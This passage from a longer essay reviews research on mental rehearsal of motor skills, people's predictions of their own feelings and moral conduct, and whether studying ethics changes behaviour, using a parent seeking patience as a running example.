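*The effects of imagery interventions in sports* (Simonsmeier et al., 2021) found a larger average effect of 0.431, but this figure covers athletes' motivation and feelings as well as their performance. The paper also found that physical practice combined with imagery worked better than physical practice alone, which contradicts the 0.62 and 0.79 in the older review.

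A group in Costa Rica has since compared mental and physical practice in two ways. Jiménez Díaz, Morera-Castro and colleagues (2022) pooled 24 studies in *Práctica mental, física o combinada en el desempeño y aprendizaje motor* and, like Feltz and colleagues, measured how much each type of practice group improved during training.

| Group | Improvement in Feltz and colleagues | Improvement in Jiménez Díaz and colleagues |
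|---|---|---|
| Physical practice | 0.79 | 1.75 |
| Combined practice | 0.62 | 1.78 |
| Mental practice | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| No practice | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The newer figures for practice are much higher, probably in part because the two reviews drew on different tasks and amounts of training. But in both, the physical group improved roughly twice as much as the mental group. The follow-up, *Physical practice, mental practice or both* (Jiménez-Diaz, Chaves-Castro and colleagues, 2023), compared the groups directly in 27 studies with 1,494 participants. By the end of training, the mental group was 0.51 ahead of people who hadn't practised, and the physical group was 1.16 ahead of the mental group. The physical and combined groups were almost exactly level.

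Jiménez-Diaz and colleagues also tested for publication bias, but they seem to have interpreted the results in reverse. They report signs of bias in three comparisons where the test found no significant evidence of it, and no signs of bias in the comparisons where it did. Interpreted in the usual way, the test suggests that the 0.51 and the 1.16 may both be inflated. The order of the groups is more trustworthy than the size of the differences between them, because almost every review has found the same order for mental practice, physical practice and no practice.

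Reviewers disagree most about the combined group. It usually does half as many real repetitions as the physical group, so if it performs as well, imagined repetitions have fully replaced half the real ones. How much real practice can be replaced seems to depend on the task. In a 1969 experiment described by Feltz and colleagues, people tried to stay on a target. Those who performed all eight trials in each block scored 4.37 on average, while those who imagined two of the eight scored 4.43, those who imagined four scored 3.98, and those who imagined six scored 2.94. But Frank and colleagues cite a later study of grasping in which people could imagine up to three-quarters of the trials and still do as well as people who performed them all.

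Some of the newest reviews cover stroke patients who imagine moving an arm in addition to having ordinary therapy. *Stroke Neurorehabilitation and the Role of Motor Imagery Training* covers eleven randomised trials with 425 patients, found in a search up to July 2025. The average benefit on a test of arm function was 0.25, but it fell to 0.08 after correction for publication bias, which could easily be due to chance. *Motor Imagery for Post-Stroke Upper Limb Recovery* reaches a similar conclusion using another test, where the gains were too small to make a noticeable difference to patients. Stroke patients have injured brains and are already having therapy, so these results can't be applied directly to a healthy beginner learning basketball, but they do make the higher uncorrected averages look less reliable.

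### What an imagined movement leaves out

When a golfer plans a three-metre putt, her brain prepares a command for her muscles. On a widely held view, it also predicts how the stroke will feel and where the ball will go. *The Role of Movement Representation Techniques in the Motor Learning Process* describes one influential version of this view, Grush's 2004 emulation theory, in which the brain builds a model of the body and its surroundings and uses it when someone imagines moving.

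When a golfer makes a real putt, her muscles carry out the command and the ball stops half a metre short. She compares this with what she expected and hits the next one harder. After a few hundred putts, both her strokes and her predictions have improved, because she corrected them a little each time the ball stopped somewhere unexpected.

When a golfer imagines a putt, she still plans the stroke and predicts its result, but her muscles don't carry it out. The imagined ball stops wherever she expects it to. If she always underestimates how much the grass slows the ball, she will do so in imagination too, and every imagined putt will still drop into the hole. She might sometimes sense that an imagined stroke was clumsy, and researchers still debate how much feedback of this kind imagery can provide. But that feedback comes from the same expectations she is trying to improve.

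A golf putting experiment that Frank and colleagues describe fits this account. People who physically practice putting usually learn more from varying their putts than from repeating the same one, but variety gave no advantage to people who only imagined putting. Frank and colleagues think variety helps because learners see the results of different strokes, and those who only imagined putting had no results to see.

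Frank and colleagues suggest that mental practice works because people who repeatedly imagine an action build a clearer idea of how it should look and feel. This "scaffold", as they call it, may be partly wrong, but it gives learners something to aim for and adjust when they start moving. In one of the group's studies, beginners imagined golf putts over three sessions. Afterwards their mental picture of the stroke was better organised and closer to an expert's (for example, it grouped the preparation separately from the moment of impact), but they were no better at getting the ball near the hole.

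The same account explains why mental practice helps more with some tasks than with others. In experiments in the 1980s, Ryan and Simons compared tasks that mainly required working out what to do, such as finding a way through a maze, with tasks that mainly required physical control, such as balancing. People who imagined the maze learned it about as well as people who practised it, because moving a hand through a maze is easy once you know the route. Physical practice was clearly better for balancing, because knowing how balancing should feel isn't enough to keep someone upright.

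Parts of the parent's morning are like the maze. She could lie in bed and work out that the shoes should go by the door before supper, that the older child can look for his own coat, and that she should kneel before she speaks. Rehearsing these steps would probably help her remember them at eight o'clock. Keeping her voice low while a child screams is more like balancing, because she may know exactly what to do and still lose control.

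### Perception or movement

Researchers disagree about whether mental practice trains the movement itself. According to Marc Jeannerod's motor simulation theory, imagining an action is performing it with the final output to the muscles blocked. Brain scans give this some support, since several areas that are active when people move are also active when they imagine moving. If the theory is right, an imagined movement should exercise nearly everything a real one does.

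Frank and colleagues think that mental practice mostly trains perception and planning, and that people have to move to turn this into motor skill. They point out that imagined and real movements activate only partly overlapping areas of the brain. In one large analysis of scans, imagined movements activated less than half the volume of brain tissue that real ones did. The primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, was often inactive during imagined movement.

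The more informative experiments change one part of a task after people have learned it. In *Skill Acquisition via Motor Imagery Relies on Both Motor and Perceptual Learning*, Ingram, Kraeutner and colleagues (2016) had people learn a sequence of responses to cues, either by making the responses or by imagining them. They then changed either the cues, from sights to sounds or the reverse, or the body part used to respond. Frank and colleagues report that new cues disrupted the imagery group more, while a change of body part disrupted the physical group more. The imagery group seem to have learned mainly what to expect and when, while the physical group had also trained a particular set of muscles. The difference was a matter of degree, though, since imagery relied on both motor and perceptual learning, as the study's title states.

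In a related experiment, people learned to move one finger between ten targets in a set order, either by physically practising or by imagining the movements. Both groups got faster at that order even with the other hand, so they had learned the route. Only those who had physically practised were faster still with the hand they had used. In other studies, researchers used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt small areas of the brain. Learning by imagining became harder when they disrupted an area at the side of the brain that helps combine vision with movement, but not when they disrupted the primary motor cortex.

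The best-known evidence that imagined practice changes the motor system is a piano study by Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1995), *Modulation of muscle responses evoked by transcranial magnetic stimulation*. Adults spent five days learning a five-finger exercise with one hand. Some played it and others only imagined playing it, while the researchers used magnetic pulses to map the area of motor cortex that controlled the finger muscles. That area grew by a similar amount in both groups. The people who had imagined the exercise also played it better than before, but not as well as those who had practised at the keyboard. Changes in the motor cortex are therefore a poor measure of how well someone has learned to play.

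Sheahan, Ingram and colleagues (2018), in *Imagery of movements immediately following performance allows learning of motor skills*, provide a different kind of evidence that imagery can help people learn motor skills. Their participants reached for a target while a force pushed the hand off course, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the opposite one. People normally can't learn to resist both forces, because the same reach requires opposite corrections and learning one undoes the other. They can learn both if each force is paired with its own follow-through, a further movement after the reach. Participants also learned when they only imagined the follow-through, but learned nothing without it. *Motor imagery enhances performance beyond the imagined action* reports that imagining a movement before the reach can help in a similar way.

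These results show that an imagined movement can affect how people learn a real one. But everyone in the experiments also made real reaches and felt the push, so they were still using real errors to correct their movements. The imagined movement seems to have kept the two lessons separate. The parent could perhaps use imagination similarly, by picturing one ending for mornings when her child is tired and another for mornings when he is defiant. She would still need the real mornings to find out what works for each.

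On the whole, the evidence favours Frank and colleagues' view that imagining mainly trains people's expectations, with some effect on movement as well. Their view also fits the meta-analyses better than a strict version of Jeannerod's theory, in which an imagined shot exercises everything except the muscles and so should help more than half as much as a real one.

### Starting from nothing

Nearly everyone who takes part in experiments on mental rehearsal has already made movements similar to the one being tested. An adult who has never played basketball, for example, has thrown things at wastepaper baskets. To find out whether people can learn a movement purely by imagining it, researchers need one that their participants have never made.

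In 2004, Mulder and colleagues ran an experiment that Frank and colleagues regard as a clear illustration of the limits of imagery. They asked people to move the big toe sideways, away from the other toes, while keeping the rest of the foot still, which many people can't do at all. Among 37 adults who couldn't, those who physically practised the movement improved, but those who only imagined it did not. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 40 people who could already move the toe a little, both kinds of practice worked.

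People can physically practise a movement they can't yet make, presumably because they can see and feel what the foot does instead, and can repeat any accidental twitch of the toe in the right direction. People who only imagine the movement never get this accidental success. They can picture a toe moving without knowing how to move it.

Gomes, Ugrinowitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Mental Practice in Novice Learners*, found much the same with a more ordinary task. They asked 60 students to move three tennis balls between six containers in a fixed order and in exactly a set time. In later tests, students who had practised physically, or both physically and mentally, did better than those who had only imagined the task, who did no better than the controls. The training consisted of just six trials, so the experiment can't rule out that more imagining would have helped. But the students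 already knew how to carry a tennis ball. They had to learn how fast to go, and someone who only imagines the task has no reliable way to check her timing.

In *Characterizing skill acquisition through motor imagery with no prior physical practice* (Kraeutner, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016), participants physically responded to a series of cues or only imagined responding. They weren't told that part of the series repeated. According to Frank and colleagues, people who only imagined their responses became faster at the repeated part than at the random parts, and the difference was about as large as in the physical group. So they had learned the sequence without physical practice. The physical group was faster at everything, including the random parts, which suggests that only real responses had improved the movement itself.

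These findings conflict less than they seem to. Imagining helped when people already had the information they needed, or could see or hear it, and failed when they could get it only by moving. Kraeutner's participants already knew how to make each response and had only to learn the order of the responses, which the cues showed them. Mulder's participants could not yet make the movement and Gomes's lacked a sense of the right speed, and both groups had to move to learn what they were missing.

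*Motor Representations and Practice Affect Brain Systems Underlying Imagery* compared brain scans of high jumpers and people who had never trained in the event as they imagined doing a high jump from a first-person perspective. The jumpers used areas involved in preparing movements, while the novices mainly used areas involved in seeing and in judging where things are. The novices may therefore have been picturing the jump more as a spectator would, even though they were trying to feel it. The sister who pictures a typical Tuesday with a five-year-old as a visitor would see it may be making a similar mistake.

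The meta-analyses are less clear about the effect of experience. Frank and colleagues conclude from the 1994 and 2020 reviews that imagery works better for people who have some experience of the task. But Feltz and Landers found no significant difference between beginners and experienced performers in 1983, and in their own summary of the 2020 review, Toth and colleagues list the length of practice, the task and the type of imagery as making a difference, but not experience. The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks, because most studies' "beginners" already have some related skill, such as having thrown a ball without ever playing basketball. Hardly any are as unfamiliar with the task as the people who could not make the toe movement at all.

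Researchers have not settled whether beginners should practise a skill physically before imagining it. Gomes and colleagues recommend some physical practice first, although the students who imagined the task first did about as well in the tests as those who tried it first. Frank and colleagues cite preliminary work in which people who imagined a skill for five days and then practised it for five improved more than people who did the reverse. Someone who has already pictured the whole action may know better what to look for when the first real attempts go wrong.

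The parent has had calm mornings on holiday and once looked cheerfully for another child's shoe, so she has something to imagine from, unlike someone who can't move her toe. Someone who had never kept her temper with anybody might get nothing from rehearsing patience until she had been patient once, perhaps by accident.

### New knowledge from old

If the imagined ball always stops where the golfer expects, how could anyone learn something new by imagining? The philosopher Sara Aronowitz and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo answer that people know a good deal they can't put into words, and that mental simulation can reveal this knowledge.

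One example of learning from mental rehearsal is imagining how far a glass can tilt before water spills. Suppose a wide glass and a narrow one are the same height and filled to the same level. Many people get it wrong when asked which would spill first as the glasses are tilted. But if they hold each glass empty, close their eyes and imagine the water in it, they tend to tilt the narrow one further, which is correct. They have poured thousands of drinks, and that experience guides their hands even though they couldn't have stated the rule. By imagining the tilt, they learn something without being given any new information.

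Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that learning from this kind of mental simulation is neither inference nor observation, because the learner couldn't say what premises she was reasoning from and there is no real water to observe. They also think that people can train themselves by repeating such simulations, and gradually come to understand why they get the answers they do.

If the parent imagines the morning several times, she may notice that her anger always starts when she looks at the clock, before anyone has lost a shoe. She already had what she needed to discover this, but no book could have told her, and she might never have reached it by argument. Imagined practice has this advantage over reflection alone. Conee's Martha similarly used two familiar reds to picture one she had never seen.

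Mental rehearsal depends on how well the person already understands the situation. People can tilt the imagined glass correctly because they have had feedback from real water since childhood. The parent has had much less feedback on how her younger son would react to a calm voice, because she has seldom tried one when he was screaming. In her imagination he may put the shoe on after two kind sentences because that is how she would like the morning to end. She would feel as sure of this as she does about the clock, and she couldn't tell from the simulation alone which of the two to believe.

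### From putting to patience

Aristotle compared virtue with skill but also thought that virtue requires the right motive and a stable character, and experiments on motor skill measure neither. They test whether people can do something when a researcher asks them to, usually within a day of the training. Everyone in a putting experiment wants the ball to go in. The parent can already speak quietly, and on most evenings she wants to, but at eight in the morning part of her would rather win the argument with her four-year-old. None of the toe or tennis ball studies includes anyone with that kind of conflict. Simonsmeier and colleagues did find that imagery affected athletes' motivation and feelings, but wanting to train harder is different from no longer wanting to win an argument.

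She also rehearses in a very different situation from the one she has to act in. Lying in bed, she can picture the heat rising in her face, but she probably can't make herself as angry as she will be after four hours' sleep with a real child screaming. In Ingram's study, people who had trained by imagining did worse when the cues changed. If something similar applies to anger, a response she has learned to an imagined scream may fail when she hears a real one. Mornings with small children also change nearly every day, and Jiménez-Diaz and colleagues found that physical practice worked better than mental practice when people had to apply a skill to a changed task, although only three studies had tested this.

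Practicing patience on real mornings has its own weakness, which is poor feedback. A golfer sees at once where the ball has stopped, but a parent whose child goes quiet may not know whether she has calmed or frightened him, and some effects of how she speaks may not appear for years. Practice with such poor feedback can teach the wrong lesson, and she has already had years of it. Real practice may therefore have less of an advantage over imagined practice for patience than for basketball, unless someone helps her read the results. If her partner told her that evening how the child's face had looked, she might learn as much as she would from several mornings without an observer.

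Mental practice may help the parent more than its small average effect suggests. Feltz and colleagues recommend mixing it with physical practice when real attempts are expensive, tiring or dangerous, even if people learn slightly less. The parent's failed attempts frighten her children, so they would be better off if she could replace even a quarter of those attempts with imagined ones and learn nearly as much. The motor experiments can only make it plausible that she could, so the evidence has to come from studies that use imagined exposure and planning to change how people behave.

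The motor experiments also suggest that an extrapolation procedure would need more than a powerful imagination. Such a procedure might let the parent picture ten thousand mornings in perfect detail, but if her son did only what she expected in each one, she would be like the golfer whose imagined putts always drop. The added detail wouldn't correct her mistake about how her son behaves. A simulated son could surprise her, because his behaviour would come from a model of him rather than from her expectations. But the model could also mislead her. If the simulated boy always calms down when she kneels beside him, she will learn to kneel, even though the real boy may need her to leave the room.

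## How well people predict their own feelings and conduct

When the parent lies in bed picturing tomorrow's search for the shoe, she has to imagine her own reactions as well as her son's. She imagines him screaming, notices that she feels fairly calm, and concludes that she could stay calm. In much of the reflection that philosophers recommend, people likewise imagine a situation and treat their response as evidence of what they would feel, do or want.

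Psychologists have tested people's predictions about themselves by describing a situation to some people and putting others into it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any gap between what the first group expects and what the second group does is a prediction error.

### Feelings that people fail to foresee

People often doubt women who stayed silent about sexual harassment because they feel sure they would have spoken up themselves. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, tested whether such predictions hold. They asked 197 young women to imagine an interview for a research assistant job in which a 32-year-old man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The women were told to say what they would do, rather than what they should do. Of the 197, 68% said they would refuse to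 answer at least one question, and 28% said they would walk out or rudely confront the interviewer.

The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women for it. Half heard the same three questions, mixed in with 13 ordinary ones. None of these 25 women refused to answer, walked out or told the interviewer off. About half just answered. Another 36% politely asked why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end of the interview, when he invited questions.

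Of the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid. Of those who went through it, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. More fearful women were less likely to challenge the interviewer, while anger made no measurable difference. Ordinary interview nerves don't explain all of the fear, because the other 25 applicants, who were asked equally surprising but harmless questions, such as whether people found them morbid, were less afraid.

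One weakness is that the second group, unlike the first, had applied for a job and had something to lose. The researchers also measured the two groups' feelings differently. The interviewees rated themselves on a list of mood words, which probably made it easier to admit to a little fear than a question about how one would feel. But a list should also make it easier to admit to anger, and fewer of them did. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why refusals fell from 68% to zero.

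These women all knew what fear was like but left it out when they pictured the interview, so their mistake didn't come from Paul's problem of valuing an unfamiliar kind of experience. *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould, 2011) suggests that a feeling people leave out can also make them behave better than they expect. Some students took a maths test on which they could easily cheat, while others heard about the test and predicted how much they would cheat. The students who took it cheated less than the others predicted. They also showed more bodily signs of arousal, such as sweating, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference. Apparently the prospect of cheating made them uneasy in a way that the other students hadn't imagined.

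This small experiment used students and a minor temptation, and the researchers measured arousal without manipulating it, so they can't be sure that it caused the honesty. Still, it gives us reason not to assume that people always flatter themselves. It also limits what the explanation can predict. If people who leave a feeling out of a forecast can turn out either braver or more timid than they expected, and either more or less honest, then knowing that the feeling is missing doesn't tell us which way the forecast is wrong. The parent can't correct her evening forecast just by assuming that she'll do worse, because on some mornings her son's frightened face might stop her in a way she hadn't imagined.

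### Feelings that people expect and don't have

People also often predict stronger feelings than they turn out to have. Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009), in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, studied 120 people who weren't Black. Some waited in a room with two actors posing as volunteers, one Black and one white. The Black man bumped the white man's knee on his way out, and in some sessions the white man then made a racist remark about him. Others read about the scene or watched it on video and predicted how they would react. They expected to be very upset and to avoid the white man as a partner for a later task. Those who heard the remark in person reported little distress, and most chose the white man as their partner.

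This has several possible explanations. Dunn, quoted in Medical News Today, suggests that witnesses calm themselves by reinterpreting the remark as a joke. The British Psychological Society describes another possibility, that people predict from their conscious attitudes but react from unconscious ones, which may include some prejudice. The Yale Daily News reported a more forgiving explanation from Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie. They thought that people who read about or watched the incident were thinking of themselves as egalitarians, and predicted what an egalitarian would feel. A person in the room, presumably, might think of herself mainly as a volunteer trying to get through an experiment.

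A later experiment by Karmali, Kawakami and colleagues (2017) counts somewhat against Dunn's suggestion. If witnesses had been upset and were working to calm themselves, they should have done worse on a test of attention, but they did better than people who had only imagined the remark. *Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019) reviewed the wider research and concluded that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. But as National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* points out, nobody asked the witnesses in the 2009 study to confront the man. They might have objected if someone had asked what they thought of him.

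Predicting one's own feelings is called affective forecasting, and Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have done much of the research on it. They argue that people usually expect an event to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than it does. One cause is that people picture the event and forget what else will be going on. In one of their studies, college football fans predicted how happy they would be in the days after a win. Fans who had first written down what else they would be doing on those days made more moderate predictions. Another cause is that people don't foresee how quickly they will adapt. Young academics expected that being denied tenure would make them unhappy for years, but people who had been denied it some years earlier were about as happy as those who had received it.

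Researchers disagree about how accurately people predict their own feelings. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that much of the apparent error comes from the wording of the questions. Suppose a student is asked how she will feel a week after failing an exam. She may take this to mean how she will feel about the exam, and answer "terrible". A week after failing, she is asked how she feels in general, and says "fine" because she is at a party. Both answers could be correct. When Levine and colleagues asked about the event both times, forecasts were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the error also appears in studies without this ambiguity.

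Later work by Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) suggests that both sides were partly right. They followed students waiting for an exam grade and Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted fairly well how intensely they would feel when they thought about the result, but were worse at predicting how often they would feel that way and what their general mood would be. If the same is true of the parent, she can probably predict how ashamed she will be when she remembers shouting, but she may overestimate how much of the day she will spend ashamed. Shame may therefore do less than she expects to stop her from shouting again the next morning.

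The same ambiguity might explain part of Kawakami's result, since someone can be disgusted by a remark and still be in a tolerable mood. It can't explain why so many witnesses chose the man as a partner.

### How much of the situation people picture

People may predict badly because researchers tell them so little about the situation. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues tested this in *What we say and what we do* (2012) by varying how much people had to imagine.

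In the real version of the experiment, each of 20 participants received £20 and met a stranger who was about to get 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could pay part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to cancel it. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by between one and ten, so a participant could leave with as much as £200. Participants watched what they thought was live video of the stranger's hand reacting to each shock. The video was a recording, and the stranger was working with the researchers.

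The participants kept an average of £12.52, so they spent about 37p on each shock. Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The researchers had also described the experiment to 88 other people, and 74% of them predicted the opposite, that people would keep less when the shocks were real.

FeldmanHall and colleagues also report that everyone in the real version kept some of the money, whereas only 7% of those who read the description said they would. The comparison is weaker because the two groups faced different choices. The description ended by asking whether people would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep it, and the results look almost exactly as they would if two people had kept everything and the other 24 nothing. In the real version, people could compromise 20 times, and someone who paid 95p each time would still count as having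 kept some money. The researchers acknowledge another difference, which is that they told recruits for the real version that it was a study of economic decisions.

Their second experiment is more informative because it used three further versions in which both the money and the shocks were imaginary. In the first, people read a longer written description. In the second, they made all 20 decisions on a computer. In the third, they also met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock. At each step, people kept more of the imaginary money. The 15 people in the third version kept about as much as those in the real one, although with such small groups the researchers could easily have missed a difference of £2 or £3.

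So people predicted much better when they had to imagine less, even with no money at stake. The last two versions suggest an explanation that has little to do with greed. They differed only in whether people met the stranger and felt the sample shock. People who did both kept more, although getting to know the victim should have made them more generous. Perhaps they had imagined something agonising and then found that the weakest shock was only uncomfortable. Those in the real version rated it 3.25 out of 10 for pain. If so, the sample shock corrected a false belief, and a fuller description might have done so just as well. Or perhaps they stopped worrying about a victim who they knew would never be hurt, and the match with the real version was a coincidence.

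The video in Kawakami's study also added detail, but it didn't make people's predictions accurate. They were only watching, whereas FeldmanHall's participants made one decision after another themselves. The parent would probably learn more about herself by rehearsing in the hallway with her partner playing the four-year-old than by picturing the same scene more vividly in bed.

### One person's imagined and real choices

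All of these experiments compare different people, so they can show that a group predicts badly on average, but someone's imagined choices might still reveal a good deal about her. If everyone overestimates their courage by the same amount, the people who expect to be bravest will still be the bravest.

To test this, researchers need both an imagined choice and a real one from the same person. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) first gave students ten imaginary dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. A week or two later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told them that the five mice would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button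 to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually got a shock. Of these students, 16% did not press the button, whereas 34% of 83 others who only read about the mice said they would not press it.

Philosophers disagree about whether pressing the button is right, so this difference doesn't show that people behaved better or worse than they imagined. The students' answers to the ten dilemmas didn't significantly predict who pressed the real button, though they did predict who would press the imaginary one. In the real choice, students who had approved more of sacrificing one to save many pressed the button faster, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

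The students were also, on average, 55% certain that no mouse would get a shock, whereas the written version asked people to assume that one would. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford criticised the study partly for relying on deception. Bostyn and colleagues found the same results when they left out the students who were certain it was a trick.

Evans and Brandt raised a more damaging, statistical objection. The ten dilemmas predicted the real choice less well than the imaginary one, but when Evans and Brandt tested the difference, it wasn't significant, so it may have been due to chance. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study was too small to settle this. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended imaginary dilemmas on other grounds, arguing that people's answers show how they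 judge others, even if those answers don't predict what anyone will do.

The larger follow-up, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, replaced the mice with human volunteers who received real shocks, which were minor but painful. Its 794 participants could let two people be shocked or shock a third person instead. They had answered the imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier, according to Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. This time their answers moderately predicted what they did, so the 2018 conclusion that imaginary choices poorly predict real ones was probably too strong.

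Participants in the follow-up faced the choice twice, and about a third of them switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Someone asked in advance about a single choice would have had no reason to mention fairness, which only came up because one person had already had a shock and another hadn't. The parent faces many such choices in the mornings, since how firmly she should speak to her older child today may depend on whom she blamed yesterday.

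Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that imaginary choices can predict real ones years later. He traced 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems online four or five years before, and gave them new dilemmas in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had consistently chosen the smaller loss of life were more likely to choose the smaller loss of money. The earlier answers predicted some other choices only weakly. The stakes were also so small that they were unlikely to frighten or anger anyone, so the experiment is better evidence that moral opinions last than that people act on them under pressure.

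### Which errors better information would correct

Some of these mistakes come from not knowing enough. The fans had forgotten about the rest of their week, and the young academics didn't know how people in their position usually recover. FeldmanHall's readers may have had the wrong idea of the shock. The parent may believe that she shouts once or twice a week until she keeps a diary and finds that she shouts on four mornings out of five. In each case, a person who learned the facts could forecast better by reflection alone, so a procedure that gave people more facts about themselves would remove many errors of this kind.

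People make other mistakes because they think about an act without the feeling that will drive it. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the hot–cold empathy gap. Calm people underestimate how much a strong feeling will change what they want. *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2012) tested this with embarrassing public performances. People are more willing to perform for money when the offer is imaginary than when it is real. Frightening them slightly beforehand made them less willing even when the offer was imaginary, which brought their answers closer to what people actually do. The fright gave them no new information about the performance, but it put them in a state more like the one they would be in on the day.

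Woodzicka and LaFrance's study is the clearest example of the second kind of mistake, and Teper's is probably another. Even in these cases, information can improve the prediction. A woman who reads that none of 25 applicants refused to answer can conclude that she probably wouldn't refuse either. But if she imagines the interview again, she may feel as angry and unafraid as before.

Most evenings, the parent can see from her diary that she will probably shout the next day, but she can't find anything in herself that would make her do it. She won't prepare if she relies on how she feels, but if she trusts the diary, she can pack the bags that night and ask her partner to handle the shoes, although she will be just as angry when the moment comes.

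People may have good reason to disown the reactions they have in the real situation, even though those reactions are a better guide to what they will do. The parent's anger over a shoe makes winning the argument seem important, but by evening she no longer thinks it was. The women's fear in the interview is different, because the man really did control whether they got the job. Woodzicka and LaFrance think that answering politely let the women register some concern without losing their chance of being hired. A woman who had imagined that her best self would walk out might decide afterwards that she had been asking too much of herself, or she might wish she had walked out. An extrapolation procedure would miss the first possibility if it used only her imagined reaction, and the second if it simply copied her conduct.

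These forecasts are also easier than the one an ideal self requires. People in the experiments predicted how they would react as they already were, mostly in a single laboratory session among strangers. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real Life Social Contexts*, question how far findings from such settings apply elsewhere. The parent, by contrast, has to predict how she would react after two years of practice had changed her. Some evidence suggests that people underestimate this kind of change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and tastes. At every age, people said they had changed a good deal over the past ten years but expected to change much less over the next ten. Memory is also unreliable, so they may have exaggerated their past change, and the true error could be smaller than it looks.

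## Whether study, imagination and virtual practice change character

Even if the parent can't foresee who she would be after two years of practice, she might become that person in an easier way. She could study ethics, lie in bed rehearsing tomorrow's search for the shoe, or put on a virtual-reality headset and deal with a computer-generated child who won't get dressed. Virtual practice is closer to real action than imagined practice, because she has to speak and move, and the child's reactions come from a program instead of her own expectations. The parent herself would also be practising, unlike in a simulated life, where a model of her would do the learning.

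Researchers have tested study, imagination and virtual practice on real people, but rarely for as long as two years, and they have mostly measured single habits or fears.

### Professors of ethics

Aristotle compared people who study ethics without acting on it to patients who ignore their doctor. If he was wrong and reflection alone does improve conduct, people who reflect on ethics for a living should behave better than their peers. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors outside philosophy. The professors rated the morality of actions such as donating blood or ignoring students' emails, then reported their own behavior. The researchers also checked voting records and sent emails that seemed to come from students, to see who replied. The ethicists did not behave significantly better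 than both other groups on any issue.

The ethicists' conduct differed from their opinions most clearly over meat. An earlier version of the paper, Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), reports that 60% of the ethicists thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the non-philosophers.

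The researchers asked about the last evening meal because people find it harder to misrepresent one dinner than their general habits. They had reason to doubt the answers about habits, since 21% of the professors who said they ate meat once a week had eaten it the night before, when at most about 14% should have. Still, 27% of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 13% of professors outside philosophy, so more ethicists may really have given it up.

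Schwitzgebel and Rust consider the explanation that reflection leads people to moral truths but has no effect on what they do. Another is that people use reflection to justify whatever they were going to do anyway. Neither fits all the results. Many of the ethicists who ate meat said it was wrong, which they would be unlikely to do if they were using philosophy to excuse it. And ethicists who thought voting important did vote more often, while among professors outside philosophy opinions about voting had no relation to turnout.

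The survey doesn't rule out that reflection improves conduct. Some people may become ethicists because they find good conduct difficult. If philosophy then raised their conduct to the average, the survey would find no difference. The survey could also miss a modest benefit. Ethicists were 8 percentage points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat the night before, but with groups of this size a gap has to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant.

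Two later surveys had similar results, with meat as a partial exception. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) reports that Schönegger and Wagner found German-speaking ethicists no better than other academics on average, although they had stricter views on eating meat and said they ate less of it. Hou and colleagues' own survey in mainland China found few differences between the groups. Only 8% of the professors they contacted replied, and ethicists were nearly three times as likely to reply as the others, so this result deserves much less weight.

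### A class about eating meat

A university can randomly assign students to different classes, which makes the effect of an ethics class easier to test than the effect of twenty years of moral philosophy. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the research on such classes and found too little to support any conclusion. He then ran an experiment with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a well-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism. Cokelet and Singer expected a class on the ethics of meat to change what students ate, while Schwitzgebel, based on his earlier work on ethicists, expected no detectable change.

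Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch a short film. The other did the same with an article about giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

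In a second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) taught the meat class to everyone but showed the film, which included scenes from factory farms, to only half of the discussion groups. They compared these students' purchases with those of students who weren't taking the courses. The table shows the share of purchases containing meat, excluding purchases under $4.99, which were mostly snacks and drinks.

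| Students | Before | After |
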